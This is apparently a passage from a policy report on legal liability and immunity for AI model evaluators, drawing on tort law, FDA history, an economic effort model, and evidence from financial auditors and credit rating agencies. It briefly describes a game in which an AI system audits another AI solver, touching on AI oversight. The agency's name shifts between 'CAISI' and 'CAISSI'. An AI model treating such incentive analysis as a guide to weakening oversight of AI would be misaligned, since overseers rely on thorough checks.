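The FTCA also bars claims "arising out of" misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this bar covers careless statements as well as deliberate ones. The buyers of a house had relied on a federal appraisal that missed serious defects, and they could not recover what they had overpaid. If a hospital bought an AI system because a CAISI report called it secure, and then lost money, its claim would probably fail for the same reason.

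A person who was physically injured could reply that the complaint is about the testing, not the report. The appeals court in *Varig* accepted this argument, though the Supreme Court then decided the case on the discretionary function exception. The distinction could have the odd result that the same missed danger leaves a patient with a possible claim and the hospital with none.

The FTCA also bars claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this bar covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. If CAISI passed a model that helped someone poison people in Toronto, the victims could not sue under the FTCA. The families in *Varig*, whose relatives died in France, would probably lose on this ground alone today.

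### Who pays when the government loses

If a lawsuit succeeded, the tester who made the mistake would pay nothing. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, a federal employee who commits a tort while doing their job is personally immune, and the victim can sue only the United States. The employee remains immune even when a legal exception blocks the claim against the government. If the government pays, it cannot recover the money from the employee.

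CAISSI may not pay the damages either, because Congress set up a permanent Judgment Fund to cover these awards. A judgment for hundreds of millions of dollars could leave the agency's budget untouched. The government as a whole paid about $525 million under the FTCA in fiscal year 2022. The embarrassment of a trial and the documents it exposed would probably influence CAISSI more than the damages.

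If CAISSI hired an outside firm to run its tests, the government would not be liable for the firm's carelessness, because the FTCA does not cover independent contractors. Victims could generally sue the firm under state law, however, so a contractor could face a real financial risk from running a test that would pose none to a federal employee.

### The position in England

Parliament removed the Crown's general immunity from tort claims in 1947, so the AI Security Institute has no blanket protection as part of a government department. A victim would still have to show that the Institute owed them a duty of care, which would be difficult. English courts seldom hold a public body liable for failing to prevent harm by someone else, unless it created the danger or took responsibility for protecting the victim. In *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1988), depositors who lost their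 money could not sue the regulator that had registered the company holding it. Physical injury can make a difference. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger who was hurt in it. But the aircraft could not legally fly without the certificate, whereas the Institute has no power to stop a release. An official who knowingly abuses their power can be liable for misfeasance in public office, but the victim must prove bad faith.

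### Why drug reviewers are cautious anyway

Government evaluators can be careful even when they face little risk of being sued. The best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its drug reviewers cannot be sued personally, and claims against the government like those over the polio vaccine are rare. Yet critics have often accused the FDA of approving good drugs too slowly.

The usual explanation is that the FDA's mistakes in approving drugs are easier to see than its mistakes in delaying them. Doctors can often identify the people injured by a harmful drug that the FDA approved. When the FDA delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and few families learn that the drug might have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug,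 but that the hearings criticizing approvals were too numerous to count.

In a broader account, *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with Congress, doctors, scientists, companies and patients, and that its officials work hard to protect that reputation. The defining episode was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better safety data. Both she and the agency gained from her caution. She became famous and received a medal from President Kennedy in 1962, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers the same year.

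But concern for reputation does not always make officials cautious. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter found that approval came faster when the disease received more media coverage or had a wealthier patient organization. Reviewers seem to respond to whoever can make their mistakes visible, and well-organized patients can draw attention to delays.

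There is some evidence that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons barely rose, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the change to 3.5% in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. But the fees paid for many more reviewers, so part of the earlier delay was due to a shortage of staff, not fear of blame.

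A deadline may also outweigh an evaluator's fear of blame. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about federal AI reviews, which the June 2026 order limits to 30 days.

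### Would blame work the same way for AI?

Blame can make drug reviewers careful because people can usually connect an injury to a drug, and the drug to the FDA's approval. Both connections are weaker for AI.

The victims of an AI disaster such as a mass poisoning might be easy to identify, but the model's role might be hard to establish. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model the attackers used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. It can also be hard to tell whether a drug caused a common harm. The painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, stayed on the market for five years, partly because heart attacks are common among people who never took it.

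Even if investigators identified the model, the public might not know what the government had tested. The FDA publishes its reasons for approving a new drug, so critics can see what its reviewers knew. Critics of CAISSI have no such record because it has stopped publishing its research.

Monitoring after release is also less developed for AI than for drugs. Drug companies must report serious side effects to the FDA, which can then reconsider its own approval. Some states require AI developers to report incidents, but the developers need not state whether a federal tester missed the danger. To learn from its mistakes, CAISI would need to compare these reports with its old test results, and it might prefer not to publish the comparison.

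The FDA can also refuse to let a company sell a drug, so it can't easily deny responsibility for one it has approved. Federal AI review is officially voluntary, so CAISSI could say that the developer made the final decision. The MONITOR Act would remove that excuse by requiring approval before release, although developers might then cite the approval in their defence.

Even with that power, AI reviewers might not become as cautious as the FDA. Patients harmed by a drug's delay are often scattered and unaware of it, but an AI developer whose model is delayed will complain at once, and can complain to the White House, where CAISSI's staff now report. If Carpenter is right that regulators respond to whoever can make their mistakes visible, AI reviewers may worry more about false alarms than about missed risks.

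## How does removing the penalty change how hard an evaluator looks?

An evaluator that reports a danger may immediately lose the business of an annoyed developer, while the penalty for missing one may come years later. A small economic model of this trade-off shows that the penalty has to be larger than one might guess before it changes anyone's behaviour.

### A model of one review

Suppose an evaluator is deciding how much to spend on testing one AI model. It earns the same fee whatever it finds, so the fee drops out of the decision. The other quantities are:

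| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *q* | Chance that the AI model is dangerous | 0.1 |
| *e* | Effort: what the evaluator spends on looking, in $ millions | The evaluator chooses |
| *h* | Chance that a missed danger goes on to cause harm | 0.05 |
| *H* | Harm to the public if it does | $1,000 million |
| *a* | Chance that blame for the harm reaches the evaluator | 0.5 |
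| *L* | What the evaluator then loses | Depends on the law |
| *A* | Business the evaluator loses by reporting a danger | $5 million |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for frontier AI, so it is important to know which conclusions still hold when the numbers change.

If there is a danger, an evaluator who puts in effort *e*, measured in millions of dollars, finds it with probability 1 − exp(−*e*). The evaluator finds 63% of dangers with the first $1 million and 63% of the rest with the second, for a total of 86%. We also assume that the developer fixes any danger the evaluator reports, at no further cost. This overstates the benefit of testing, since developers sometimes release a model despite a warning.

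A missed danger costs the evaluator *haL* on average, and a reported one costs it *A*. Its expected cost for the whole review is therefore:

e + q [exp(−e) haL + (1 − exp(−e)) A]

An extra dollar of testing saves the evaluator q exp(−e)(haL − A) dollars. It keeps spending until that saving has shrunk to one dollar, which gives its best effort:

e = ln(q(haL − A))

If q(haL − A) is 1 or less, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the evaluator spends nothing.

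The best effort for the public is ln(qhH), which differs from what is best for the evaluator. The public bears the whole harm *H* whether or not anyone traces it to the evaluator, and it has no stake in *A*, because the business that one evaluator loses goes to another.

| Situation | Spending on tests | Dangers found | Expected harm per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the public | $1.61 million | 80% | $1.0 million |
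| Full liability (*L* = $1,000 million) | $0.69 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
| Immunity, with a $100 million licence at stake | Nothing | None | $5.0 million |

In the last row, a missed danger costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million), while reporting one costs $5 million. The evaluator would therefore rather not know about the danger, even if testing were free. Counting both harm and testing costs, the public is about $1.8 million worse off per review than under full liability.

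At an intermediate value of *haL*, such as $10 million, an evaluator would report a danger it stumbled on but would not pay to look for one, which is moral hazard. Once *haL* falls below *A*, the evaluator has a reason to hide what it finds, a problem closer to capture. The equations assume that it reports everything, so they may make an immune evaluator look better than it is.

### Which assumptions matter

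Under full liability, the share of dangers the evaluator finds falls from 80% to 50% because it may escape blame for those it misses and loses business by reporting those it finds. The uncertainty of blame has the larger effect. If the evaluator escaped blame half the time but lost no business by reporting, it would find 60% of dangers, whereas if it were always blamed but reporting still cost it $5 million, it would find 78%.

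Under immunity, the evaluator's decision not to look depends much less on lost business. Even with *A* at zero and the $100 million licence at stake, q(haL − A) is only 0.25, so the evaluator still doesn't look. The licence is worth too little given how unlikely the evaluator is to lose it. With the other numbers unchanged, *L* has to exceed $600 million before the evaluator spends anything on looking, or $400 million if reporting loses it no business.

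That threshold depends on how rarely missed dangers lead to harm. If they did so half the time instead of one time in 20, the threat of losing the same $100 million licence would lead the evaluator to find 50% of them, the same share as with $1 billion of liability in the original example. So this threat could work well for frequent, visible failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, but still give the evaluator no reason to look for the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

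If each test cost a tenth as much, the $100 million licence would support finding 60% of dangers with *A* at zero, and none with *A* at $5 million. When testing is cheap, lost business becomes the main thing that stops an evaluator from looking.

Delay weakens the incentive that liability creates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment. At an 8% discount rate, a $1 billion judgment ten years away is worth about $463 million today. That is below the $600 million threshold, so the evaluator in the example would stop looking even though the law held it fully liable.

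### Moral hazard and hidden effort

Kenneth Arrow described the idea behind the model in 1963, when he wrote about moral hazard in medical insurance. Like an AI evaluator, a doctor who certifies that a patient needs a treatment acts as a check, in this case on behalf of the insurance company. Arrow called this "a far from perfect check", because nobody controls the doctors and they may find it convenient, or pleasing to their patients, to prescribe more. He thought the problem was probably smaller in surgery and hospital care, where colleagues could see what was going on. An evaluator testing a secret AI model under a confidentiality agreement seems more like a doctor in private practice, whose work colleagues are less able to see.

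Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modeled an employer who can see results but not effort. In one example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine keeps running. If the employer pays by results, the repairman bears the risk of bad luck and wants compensation for it. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman under the best available contract puts in half the effort he would if the employer could watch him.

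Results are a far worse guide to effort in AI evaluation. In the model, an evaluator that never looks for dangers is blamed for a disaster once in 400 reviews, while one that finds half of all dangers is blamed once in 800. The FRONTIER Act would produce about ten reviews a year, from roughly five companies reporting every six months. A single evaluator could do all of them without ever running a test and expect to go 40 years before anyone blamed it, so its record would look almost the same as a careful firm's.

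Holmstrom also proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is the theoretical case for back-checks, which can be done before a disaster happens.

Effort can vanish even without an immunity clause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers companies that deploy AI and decide how much to spend on verification. Each pays the full cost of its own checking but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the tools and precedents help everyone. In the extreme case, every company leaves the work to others and total effort falls to zero. The paper's remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance, both of which make checking worth paying for.

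### Evaluators that could never pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment will behave as if it were $30,000. He proved that if such people must pay for every accident they cause, they take no care when their assets are low enough, and more care as their assets grow.

In the example, *L* has to exceed $600 million, so a verifier worth $30 million would not look for dangers whether or not Congress protected it from lawsuits. Immunity changes the behaviour only of firms rich enough for the threat of a lawsuit to have made them look. If the market consists of small specialist firms, enacting or repealing a clause like section 5(q) might have little effect on how carefully they test.

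In the example so far, the evaluator pays for every miss that someone traces to it, however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. American courts would more often ask whether the evaluator was negligent. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability instead of only reducing its chance of having to pay.

Suppose courts in the example could see how much testing an evaluator did and required the public's optimum of $1.61 million. Meeting that standard would cost the evaluator about $2.0 million per review, including the business lost by reporting dangers. Falling short would cost at least $2.2 million, including expected damages. The evaluator would therefore meet the standard and find 80% of dangers, up from 50% under strict liability. An evaluator with less than about $870 million to lose would still fall short.

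A standard that is slightly too high can undo this. After a disaster, a court might demand enough testing to find 90% of dangers. That would cost the evaluator about $2.75 million per review, so it would give up on the standard, spend $0.69 million and risk the penalty. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* reports a similar effect in a model of financial auditing, where stricter standards lead some of the less skilled auditors to do worse audits.

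Liability insurance could let small firms pay large judgments, but Shavell showed that compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care only if insurers can observe how careful a client is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise the client takes no care, since the insurer pays either way. An insurer of AI evaluators would have to distinguish thorough tests from superficial ones, which customers and governments also find difficult.

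However, Shavell's result that poorer firms take less care doesn't always hold when people dislike risk. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that some parties who could not pay in full may take more care than some who could. The owner of a small testing firm who has put her life savings into it may be more careful than these calculations suggest.

### Pride, mission and reputation

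Few people who test AI models for a living would recognise themselves in an evaluator that cares only about money. Three more terms bring the model closer to them. Let *P* be the value that the staff place on finding a danger, out of professional pride. Let *m* be the weight they give to harm suffered by the public, where 1 means that they mind it as much as a loss of their own. Let *R* be the future business that the evaluator loses if people blame it for a disaster. Its best effort becomes:

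e = ln(q(P + mhH + ha(L + R) − A))

An immune evaluator with a $100 million licence starts to look for dangers when the three new terms total more than $12.5 million. The table shows how much each term would have to be worth on its own.

| Motive | Needed before the evaluator looks at all | Needed to find 50% of dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pride (*P*) | $12.5 million per danger found | $22.5 million |
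| Mission (*m*) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Reputation (*R*) | $500 million of future business | $900 million |

A sense of mission works best. An organization that gave public harm its full weight would find 79% of dangers without any liability, which is close to the public's optimum. A weight of 0.45 doesn't seem unrealistic for a non-profit founded out of fear of an AI catastrophe. But the non-profit still needs money. If donors give it $300,000 for a review, it will find about a quarter of the dangers, however much it cares about public harm.

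Pride could also make evaluators look harder. The sum of $12.5 million sounds absurd for one tester, but it comes to $250,000 each for a team of 50, and a famous discovery can establish a tester's career. However, evaluators motivated by pride tend to look harder for interesting dangers than for dull ones.

Reputation, like liability, works poorly here because the penalty is rare. An evaluator loses its good name only after a disaster that someone traces back to it. For a verifier with revenue of $20 million a year, $500 million is 25 years of revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of independent auditors, is more hopeful and holds that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. That may be true among experts who can read the methods section. But the proposal also warns that an auditor may believe its future work or access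 depends on favourable findings, even when its fee doesn't.

Reputation gives an evaluator a much stronger incentive if it depends on what the evaluator finds. Suppose customers and insurers sought out evaluators known for catching dangers, so that reporting a real one brought in $20 million of new business instead of losing $5 million. The licence alone would then be enough for the evaluator to find 56% of dangers, more than it would find if it faced $1 billion of liability.

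Concern for reputation can lead public officials to make worse decisions. Leaver's *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behavior* models officials who want to serve the public but also want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of the news. Her data on US state utility commissions and electric companies fitted this account but not the theory that industry had captured the commissions.

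### When the penalty is too heavy

Raising *L* makes the evaluator search harder, but it also gives it more reason to look for other ways to protect itself. The easiest is to warn about everything, which the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules might also encourage. If an evaluator can attach a general warning to its report, such as "this model may assist sophisticated cyberattacks", and the warning protects it completely when something goes wrong, it has no need to test.

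Under full liability, an honest review costs the evaluator $2.2 million: $0.69 million for testing, $0.25 million in expected lost business and $1.25 million in expected damages. If annoying the client with the vague warning would cost less than that, the evaluator does better to skip the tests and issue the warning every time. This threshold rises to almost $4 million when *L* is $5 billion, but is only $250,000 under immunity. Since only one AI model in ten is dangerous, nine out of ten of these warnings would be false alarms, and developers would soon learn to ignore them all.

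This is the model's best argument for limiting liability. It depends on courts accepting vague warnings as a defence, and a judge might reasonably reject a warning that appeared word for word in every report. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) found field evidence that auditors in US states with heavier liability warn more often about financially distressed clients, though the extra warnings could reflect either more care or more defensiveness.

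An evaluator can also protect itself by promising less. If its contract covers only cyberattack tests, it can hardly be blamed when the model helps someone make a pathogen. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that narrow scopes let companies meet their commitments in form while critical risks go unexamined. Careful wording has a similar effect. "Our tests did not elicit the behaviour under the conditions described" may be true but give the reader almost no information about whether the model is safe.

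Some auditors consider how a lawsuit might go when they choose clients, a factor unrelated to which clients most need an audit. Gies College of Business (2025) published advice that, before accepting a client, auditors should consider where a trial would take place and who would sit on the jury. According to this advice, well-educated jurors with business experience follow the technical evidence better, while a jury near the client's headquarters may side with the local company.

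Evaluators respond to the penalty they expect. Peecher and Zhou (2025) report that financial auditors systematically underestimate their risk of litigation, and note that a client or third party can sue even after a high-quality audit. In the model, *a* is therefore the evaluator's guess. A firm that guesses too low will test too little, and one big verdict against a competitor could then scare it into refusing work.

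Liability may drive evaluators out of the market, but this is less certain than the auditing profession tends to claim. Laux and Newman, in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, model a company that needs an audit to raise money from investors. In the model, larger damages raise audit quality and fees, and make auditors less likely to turn clients away. Investors who expect compensation after a bad audit lend on better terms, and the company can pass that saving on to the auditor. Legal fees, criminal penalties and damaged reputations have the opposite effect, because they cost the auditor money that no investor receives. Auditors reject the most clients when the legal regime is very weak or very strict.

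The reassuring half of this result probably doesn't carry over to AI. It holds because the people who would collect the damages also finance the client. The victims of an AI disaster are mostly strangers who have paid the developer nothing, so they can't offer it better terms in return for a right to sue its evaluator. The developer would have to pay the higher fee itself, and the evaluator would be more likely to turn down the work.

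Rich firms can also avoid the penalty by putting their wealth out of reach. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that if auditors could limit their liability by incorporating, the wealthiest would do so and move their wealth out of the firm. A large consultancy could do the same by testing AI models through a subsidiary that carries its famous name but has few assets, so victims could collect very little.

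### When developers react to the evaluator

So far *q*, the chance that a model is dangerous, has been fixed. But it depends on how much care developers take, and they will notice how closely anyone is checking. Under full liability, the evaluator in the example tests a model only if *q* is above 5%, so a developer that knew this could let the risk rise to 5% without being tested.

Economists call a related result the paradox of penalties. Suppose a developer chooses whether to cut corners and an evaluator chooses whether to inspect, each trying to anticipate the other. If the developer faces a larger fine, it is more cautious at first, so the evaluator inspects less, and the developer goes back to cutting corners as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reproduces this result in a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. In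 that game, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards.

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies to find which rewards would keep the auditors thorough. Auditors and companies gradually copy their most successful peers. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a shallow one never does, but being thorough reduces an auditor's profit by one unit. The companies are racing to market and can go faster by neglecting safety. They know whether their auditor is thorough before they decide how to behave, and some behave safely only if it is. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart.

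The table gives an auditor's profit when it faces companies of that last sort and the government pays 1.2 units.

| What the government pays for | Thorough auditor | Shallow auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Every audit | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Every audit, but it takes the money back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a thorough auditor deters companies from unsafe behaviour, which leaves it nobody to catch and no bounty to earn. It then stops being thorough, and the companies become unsafe again. Only the last scheme, which Bova et al. call "Vigilant Incentives", makes thoroughness profitable. In their simulations, many auditors became thorough, though not all, and unsafe behaviour fell where the risk was high enough to matter. If bounties made up even 20% of the payments, the system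 collapsed. Bova et al. warn that auditors who earn trust mainly by exposing unsafe companies would also lose their reward once companies behave safely.

They also tried a direct penalty for negligent auditors. A large enough penalty eliminated shallow auditing except where the risks were very low. But they caution that if thorough auditors also faced a serious chance of being fined, nobody might enter the market.

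All of this is theory, and several assumptions favour the scheme. The scheme became less effective when Bova et al. cut the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to about five. They discuss capture but leave it out of the equations, so no developer in the simulation quietly rewards a lenient auditor. Thorough auditing can also slow down companies when the risk is too low to justify it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses a similar method and also finds that regulators' own incentives matter, and that regulation works only if it doesn't cost too much to carry out.

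The most demanding assumption is that the government discovers what a shallow auditor missed. Bova et al. acknowledge that it would need to monitor AI companies independently. This assumption greatly affects how much the evaluator must have at stake. In the earlier example, the evaluator needed more than $600 million at stake before it would look, because it lost the money only if a disaster happened and someone blamed it. If it were certain to lose the money after any miss, $15 million would be enough. The government could take that amount back even from an evaluator that victims cannot sue.

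## Does the threat of liability make auditors more careful?

Researchers have studied this question mostly in financial auditing, where American lawmakers and judges have changed auditors' liability several times and auditors issue a kind of warning that is easy to count. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a client can stay in business for another year must say so in the audit report. A bankruptcy without this "going-concern" warning may mean the auditor missed a risk, and a warning to a company that survives looks like a false alarm.

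These warnings are common. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* estimated that auditors would issue 1,782 of them for the 2019 financial year. But they precede only about half of all bankruptcies, according to research cited in *There's no place like home*. Auditors must miss some of the other half through bad luck, since a company can collapse because of something that happens after the audit. Counting warnings before and after a change in the law therefore shows whether auditors behave differently, but not whether they have become better at their job.

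### When Congress made auditors harder to sue

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for shareholders to bring class actions against auditors and generally limited an auditor's payment to its share of the blame. Before the Act, an auditor that was 10% to blame might have had to pay the whole judgment if its client was bankrupt, which is when shareholders complain that the auditor didn't warn them.

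Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarizes his study with K. Raghunandan of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. They examined the last audit report before each bankruptcy, controlling for the company's size, its financial stress and whether it had already defaulted. Auditors gave fewer warnings after the Act. The drop came among companies under low stress, where auditors had the most room for judgement. The Act had also written the profession's going-concern rules into federal law, which should have made auditors warn more, if anything.

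All 383 companies went bankrupt, so the study covers missed risks but cannot show whether false alarms fell too. A follow-up, *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002), examined the audit reports of 1,871 companies under financial stress. Auditors were less likely to issue warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000.

The further fall by 1999–2000 is hard to attribute to the 1995 Act alone. Auditors may have needed a few years to learn how courts would apply it, and Congress restricted securities class actions further in 1998. But the stock market boom of the late 1990s may also have made auditors more optimistic than their clients' accounts justified. The Act applied nationwide at once, so neither study has unaffected auditors for comparison.

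Public anger and the threat of new regulation apparently also have some of the same effect on auditors as lawsuits. In 2005 Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama reported that auditors had become more likely to warn before a bankruptcy after December 2001, the month Enron collapsed, although the 1995 Act was still in force.

A warning protects the auditor who gives it. *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2013) describes research covering 24 years, in which going-concern warnings reduced the total amount auditors paid in settlements.

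### Comparing American states

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* found more warnings in high-liability states and also examined two sudden changes in state law. California's Supreme Court sharply restricted outsiders' negligence claims against auditors in 1992, and New Jersey's legislature did the same in 1995. In both states, auditors became less likely to warn about distressed clients, relative to auditors in other states over the same period. A recession or a new federal law would have affected the other states too, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

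This is probably the best evidence that reducing liability reduces warnings. But it comes from only two states, whose economies could have differed from the rest of the country in ways the study did not capture. The change was also much narrower than full immunity, because clients could still sue their auditors, and outsiders could still sue over fraud by an auditor.

Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied insurance companies in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*. An insurer has to estimate how much money to set aside for future claims, and a cautious auditor will push for a larger amount. Using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004, they found evidence that state liability rules affect how auditors behave. But a larger reserve is not necessarily more accurate.

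Corrections to published accounts are a better measure of audit quality, because they show that the original figures were wrong. Al-Hadi and colleagues found in 2022 that companies had to correct their accounts less often where outsiders could more easily sue auditors. This suggests that liability improves audits as well as making auditors more defensive, though some errors are never discovered and so never corrected.

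### When partners' own money is at stake

Liability might matter more to the partners who run an audit firm if they could lose their homes. Partners in a traditional firm are personally responsible for its debts, whereas a limited liability partnership (LLP) generally protects its partners' personal assets. In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, Lennox and Li studied British audit firms that became LLPs. Larger firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to switch, much as Dye had predicted. Lennox and Li found no evidence that the firms' audit quality, market share or fees fell after the switch.

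This result weakens the case that removing a penalty makes evaluators careless. However, the firm could still lose its capital and insurance cover in a lawsuit, so the partners still had a business to protect. The firms also chose when to switch, and those confident in their work may have switched for other reasons. Their mix of public and private clients also changed, which makes it harder to compare their audits before and after the switch.

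Evidence from China suggests that liability makes auditors more careful. Firth, Mo and Wong reported in 2012 that audit partnerships with unlimited liability were more willing to issue critical opinions than firms with limited liability. But the study compared different kinds of firm, and cautious auditors may prefer one kind to the other.

### Experiments with artificial markets

In a 1992 laboratory experiment, Dopuch and King changed only the liability rule in a market where sellers could hire "verifiers" to examine an asset before buyers bid for it. They compared no liability, liability for negligence, and strict liability. The market worked best under the negligence rule. Under strict liability, verifiers became too expensive and sellers tended to stop hiring them.

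In 2000 King and Schwartz tested four combinations of liability rule and damages. Participants generally responded in the direction that economic theory predicted, but not always by the predicted amount. This is a reason to trust the effort model more for the direction of effects than for exact thresholds.

The participants in these experiments played for small sums and had no careers to protect. They also learned within minutes whether they had made a mistake and could adjust in the next round, whereas an AI evaluator might wait decades to find out.

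### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more than financial auditors do, because they judge future risk instead of checking past accounts. They grade borrowers from AAA, the safest, to D, for default. The three largest, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, earn 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid, partly because photocopiers let investors share the agencies' reports without buying them. Under this "issuer-pays" model, a borrower can approach several agencies and hire the most generous. By early 2007, 53% of Moody's revenue came from structured products, which are investments built from bundles of loans such as mortgages. Many highly rated structured products collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

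The agencies also had something close to evaluator immunity. They argued that the First Amendment protected ratings as opinions, so an investor had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Investors filed dozens of lawsuits after the crash, but by October 2010 the agencies had largely persuaded judges to dismiss them early (Sack and Wilderman, 2010, *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies*). The protection had limits, though. S&P later paid about $1.4 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states, and Moody's paid about $864 million.

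This near-immunity may have contributed to the inflated ratings, but the agencies also had other reasons to be generous. Apart from the fees, government rules encouraged or required many investors to hold highly rated products, so a high rating was valuable to a borrower even if nobody believed it. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls this a "regulatory license". Nobody can tell from the crisis alone how much better the ratings would have been if investors could have sued more easily.

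### What Dodd-Frank did to ratings

In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue credit rating agencies. An investor suing under the main federal fraud rule could now rely on evidence that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The act also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend an agency from rating a whole class of products if its ratings were inaccurate.

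The Act also exposed the agencies to liability as experts for ratings in the documents companies use to sell bonds. The agencies then refused to let companies use their ratings in those documents, and the market for new bonds backed by loans froze. On July 22, a day after the president signed the Act, the SEC allowed Ford's finance company to leave the ratings out. It later extended this permission indefinitely. Partnoy argues that the SEC defied Congress, and Congress did nothing about it.

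The episode supports the fear that liability will drive evaluators away. It also shows how a few dominant firms can avoid liability by refusing to work when the government depends on them. A handful of AI verifiers could be in the same position.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the remaining threat of lawsuits and sanctions improved ratings. They used 26,625 rating announcements, made between January 2006 and May 2012, for the bonds of non-financial American companies. Their main concern was that an agency might face a lawsuit for rating a borrower too highly, but hardly anyone would sue it for being too harsh. The agencies could therefore protect themselves by lowering ratings without learning anything more about the borrowers.

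The study found that, after allowing for differences between the companies, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times higher once the Act had passed. For a typical bond, the chance rose by about 14 percentage points. The study also looked at how much prices fell after an agency lowered a rating, since investors should react less if they think the agency is only protecting itself.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
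| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in bond price after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Average change in share price after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |
| False warnings as a share of all announcements, unadjusted | 44.8% | 39.2% |

The last row shows how much the finding depends on statistical adjustment. False warnings became less common because companies were recovering from the recession, but Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the number should have fallen further. Their results held when they added measures of the economy, and the effects were larger in industries where Moody's and S&P faced less competition from Fitch and so had more business to protect.

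Their definition of a false warning is a more serious weakness. They counted any "speculative grade" rating (BB+ or lower) as a false warning if the borrower did not default within a year. But a BB+ rating does not mean that the agency expects a default within a year, and most borrowers with that rating repay their debts. Since defaults were rare, the measure was almost a count of low ratings. Yet when they estimated the effect on low ratings separately, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.19, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

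The study also could not measure missed risks, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating (BBB− or better). It did not cover structured products, where the agencies had made the mistakes that led to the Act. It may show that liability made the agencies more defensive about a product they were already rating fairly well.

The lawsuits may not even explain why downgrades became less informative. Dodd-Frank also ended a rule that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then told the agencies less bad news, so downgrades came later. Investors would react less to a late downgrade, even an honest one. But Partnoy contends that the SEC undermined this reform too, so it is unclear how much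 access the agencies lost.

### What later studies of ratings found

Several later studies reached more favourable conclusions. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam examined 1,180 rating events between January 2003 and May 2014. They separated the years before the financial crisis from the crisis itself, when prices reacted most strongly to downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues had combined the two periods, which may partly explain why reactions seemed to weaken after the Act.

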